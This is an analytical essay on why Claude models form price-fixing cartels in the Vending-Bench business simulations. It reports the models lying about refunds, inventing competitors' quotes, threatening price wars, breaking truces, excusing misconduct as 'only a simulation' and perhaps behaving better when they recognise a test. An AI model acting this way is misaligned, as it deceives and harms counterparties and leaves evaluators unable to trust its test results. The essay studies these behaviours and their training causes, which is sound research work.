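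Imitation also affects which tendencies a model has when reward training starts. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which these existing tendencies shape what reward training amplifies. The formula for spreading traits shows a simple version of this. With the same advantage in reward, a trait that appears in a fifth of attempts will at first gain share 160 times as fast as one that appears in one attempt in a thousand.

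### Competing vending machines

The best way to separate these explanations is to change one part of a model's training and see what happens to its behaviour. For competing language models, the closest thing to such an experiment is a comparison of successive versions of Claude in Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs.

In the basic version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The goal is to finish with as much money as possible. The model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so price wars are common.

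Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average in the basic version of Vending-Bench, and formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena version. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists practices found in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including forming cartels, lying about having paid refunds, and using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

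Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 4.8 that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and on coping with hostile agents unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour. It left this training out for Opus 4.8.

### Did Opus 4.8 stop?

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 did not show the same misbehaviour as Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models.

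The two accounts mostly concern different tests. Anthropic was summarising Andon Labs' review of the basic version, where a model has no rival models to form a cartel with. Andon Labs' own post also covers the Arena. It confirms that, as far as Andon Labs could find, the lying and the attempts to control competitors had stopped, but the price-fixing had not. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether its plan counted as collusion, then went ahead and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened competitors with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price.

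The change in training coincided with the end of some of the misbehaviour, but it is harder to say that it was the cause, because the two models differed in many other ways. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 more honest than Opus 4.7 in most respects, less reckless with tools, and less likely to cheat when an office task was impossible. Removing one component might have had all these effects, but so might other changes. Opus 4.8 was also better at telling real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks. In a UK AI Security Institute test, it was right 79% of the time and Opus 4.7 68%, so some of its better behaviour could come from recognising that it was being tested.

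Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. A model that bargains badly may organise fewer cartels for that reason alone. Its poor performance was partly due to using about five times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting, which meant it had to compress its memory more often. It did better with less reasoning, but still not as well as Opus 4.7.

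When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, its reasons seemed practical. In one case it called colluding "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused, citing ethics and integrity. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acts, but if this difference is real, Opus 4.8 might collude more when it expects no penalty.

### Fable 5 and Opus 5

Some of the misbehaviour soon returned with Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never accepted one.

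In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the 13 cartel runs had been distributed at random among the 24, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8, so email volume cannot be the whole explanation.

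Despite the cartels, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both of its competitors. It might have earned even less without the cartels, but they were not clearly profitable.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes similar behaviour in Opus 5, which made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards coordinating prices anyway. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

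| Claude model | Lying, or control over competitors | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | None found | Yes, but less often |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes, and it proposed every cartel in the Arena |
| Opus 5 | Yes | Yes, though it often broke truces |

If the later models' training included something like the component Anthropic had removed, the return of the lying would support Anthropic's explanation. If it did not, some other part of training must be able to produce the same behaviour. Andon Labs' tests cannot show which is the case. The rates of price-fixing are also not strictly comparable, because a cartel needs a willing partner and the competitors changed from test to test.

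GPT-5.5 refused to collude even though it faced the same customers and had the same chance to profit as the two Claude models, so the Arena's incentives can't explain the collusion by themselves. The difference must come from how the developers made the models. But training explains everything a model does in this broad sense, so the explanation is useful only if someone names the part of training responsible and shows that the behaviour changes with it. Anthropic named a part, but a proper test would compare two models that differ only in that part.

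Andon Labs combines the two readings, suggesting that models want to misbehave if their training environment rewards it, but look for excuses because they don't want to think of themselves as bad. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", yet later in the same run it considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how harmful it is. Training that penalised only detected misbehaviour could have this effect, but so could imitating people who are careful not to get caught.

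### What each explanation predicts

Changing the incentives, the framing or the training would have different effects depending on which explanation is correct. The table uses collusion as an example and adds a third explanation, in which the model works out during the run that colluding would serve its goal.

| Change | If reward taught it | If the model imitates | If the model plans towards a goal |
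|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion stops paying during a run | Continues out of habit | Continues while the scene still resembles a business story | Stops once the model notices |
| Same payoffs, but no mention of firms or money | Weakens if the task no longer resembles training | Weakens sharply | Continues |
| Later training penalises collusion | Fades | Fades more slowly, or returns in other stories | Fades only if the goal or the expected penalty changes |
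| A different teacher or different text before reward training | Changes little if reward training is long | Changes a lot | Changes if the new material gives the model another goal |

How quickly a habit fades depends on how much weight the learner gives to recent experience. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models learners that move between interacting with people and a "sandbox" that rewards only finishing tasks. Suppose a learner keeps an estimate of how often restraint is rewarded, which starts near 1 because restraint was always rewarded among people but never is in the sandbox. If each new experience counts for a tenth of the estimate, the estimate falls below one half after seven sandbox tasks, whether the learner spent 100 or 100,000 tasks among people. A learner that weights every experience equally would need more than 100 sandbox tasks in the first case and more than 100,000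 in the second. If language models are more like the learner that favours recent experience, a short period of training that ignores honesty could undo much of the earlier training.

Changing the rewards can also improve behaviour well beyond the rewarded tasks, though the size of the effect depends on the model. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved a model's results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this on a small open model with only 100 training steps, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

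Changing the framing takes less work than retraining a model, but telling Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 that the customers were real would reveal little about why they collude. Both often identified the setting as a simulation and sometimes used this to excuse what they did. If they colluded less when told the customers were real, they might be imitating people who behave better outside games, or they might have a goal of making money that they set aside out of concern for real customers. Describing the same market as an abstract game with numbers would be a better test, because a model that plans how to make money should still work out how to form a cartel, while a model that imitates people would have no business story to follow.

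The timing of broken truces could also help distinguish planning from imitation. Opus 4.8 kept notes with names like "endgame_plan", so it evidently knew that its simulated year would end. A seller that plans for profit has the most reason to undercut near the end, when a price war can no longer cost it much, whereas one that imitates ruthless businesspeople might undercut at any time. If Opus 5's 11 broken truces fell mostly in the last weeks of the year, that would suggest planning, even if it learned to plan that way from training on business tasks.
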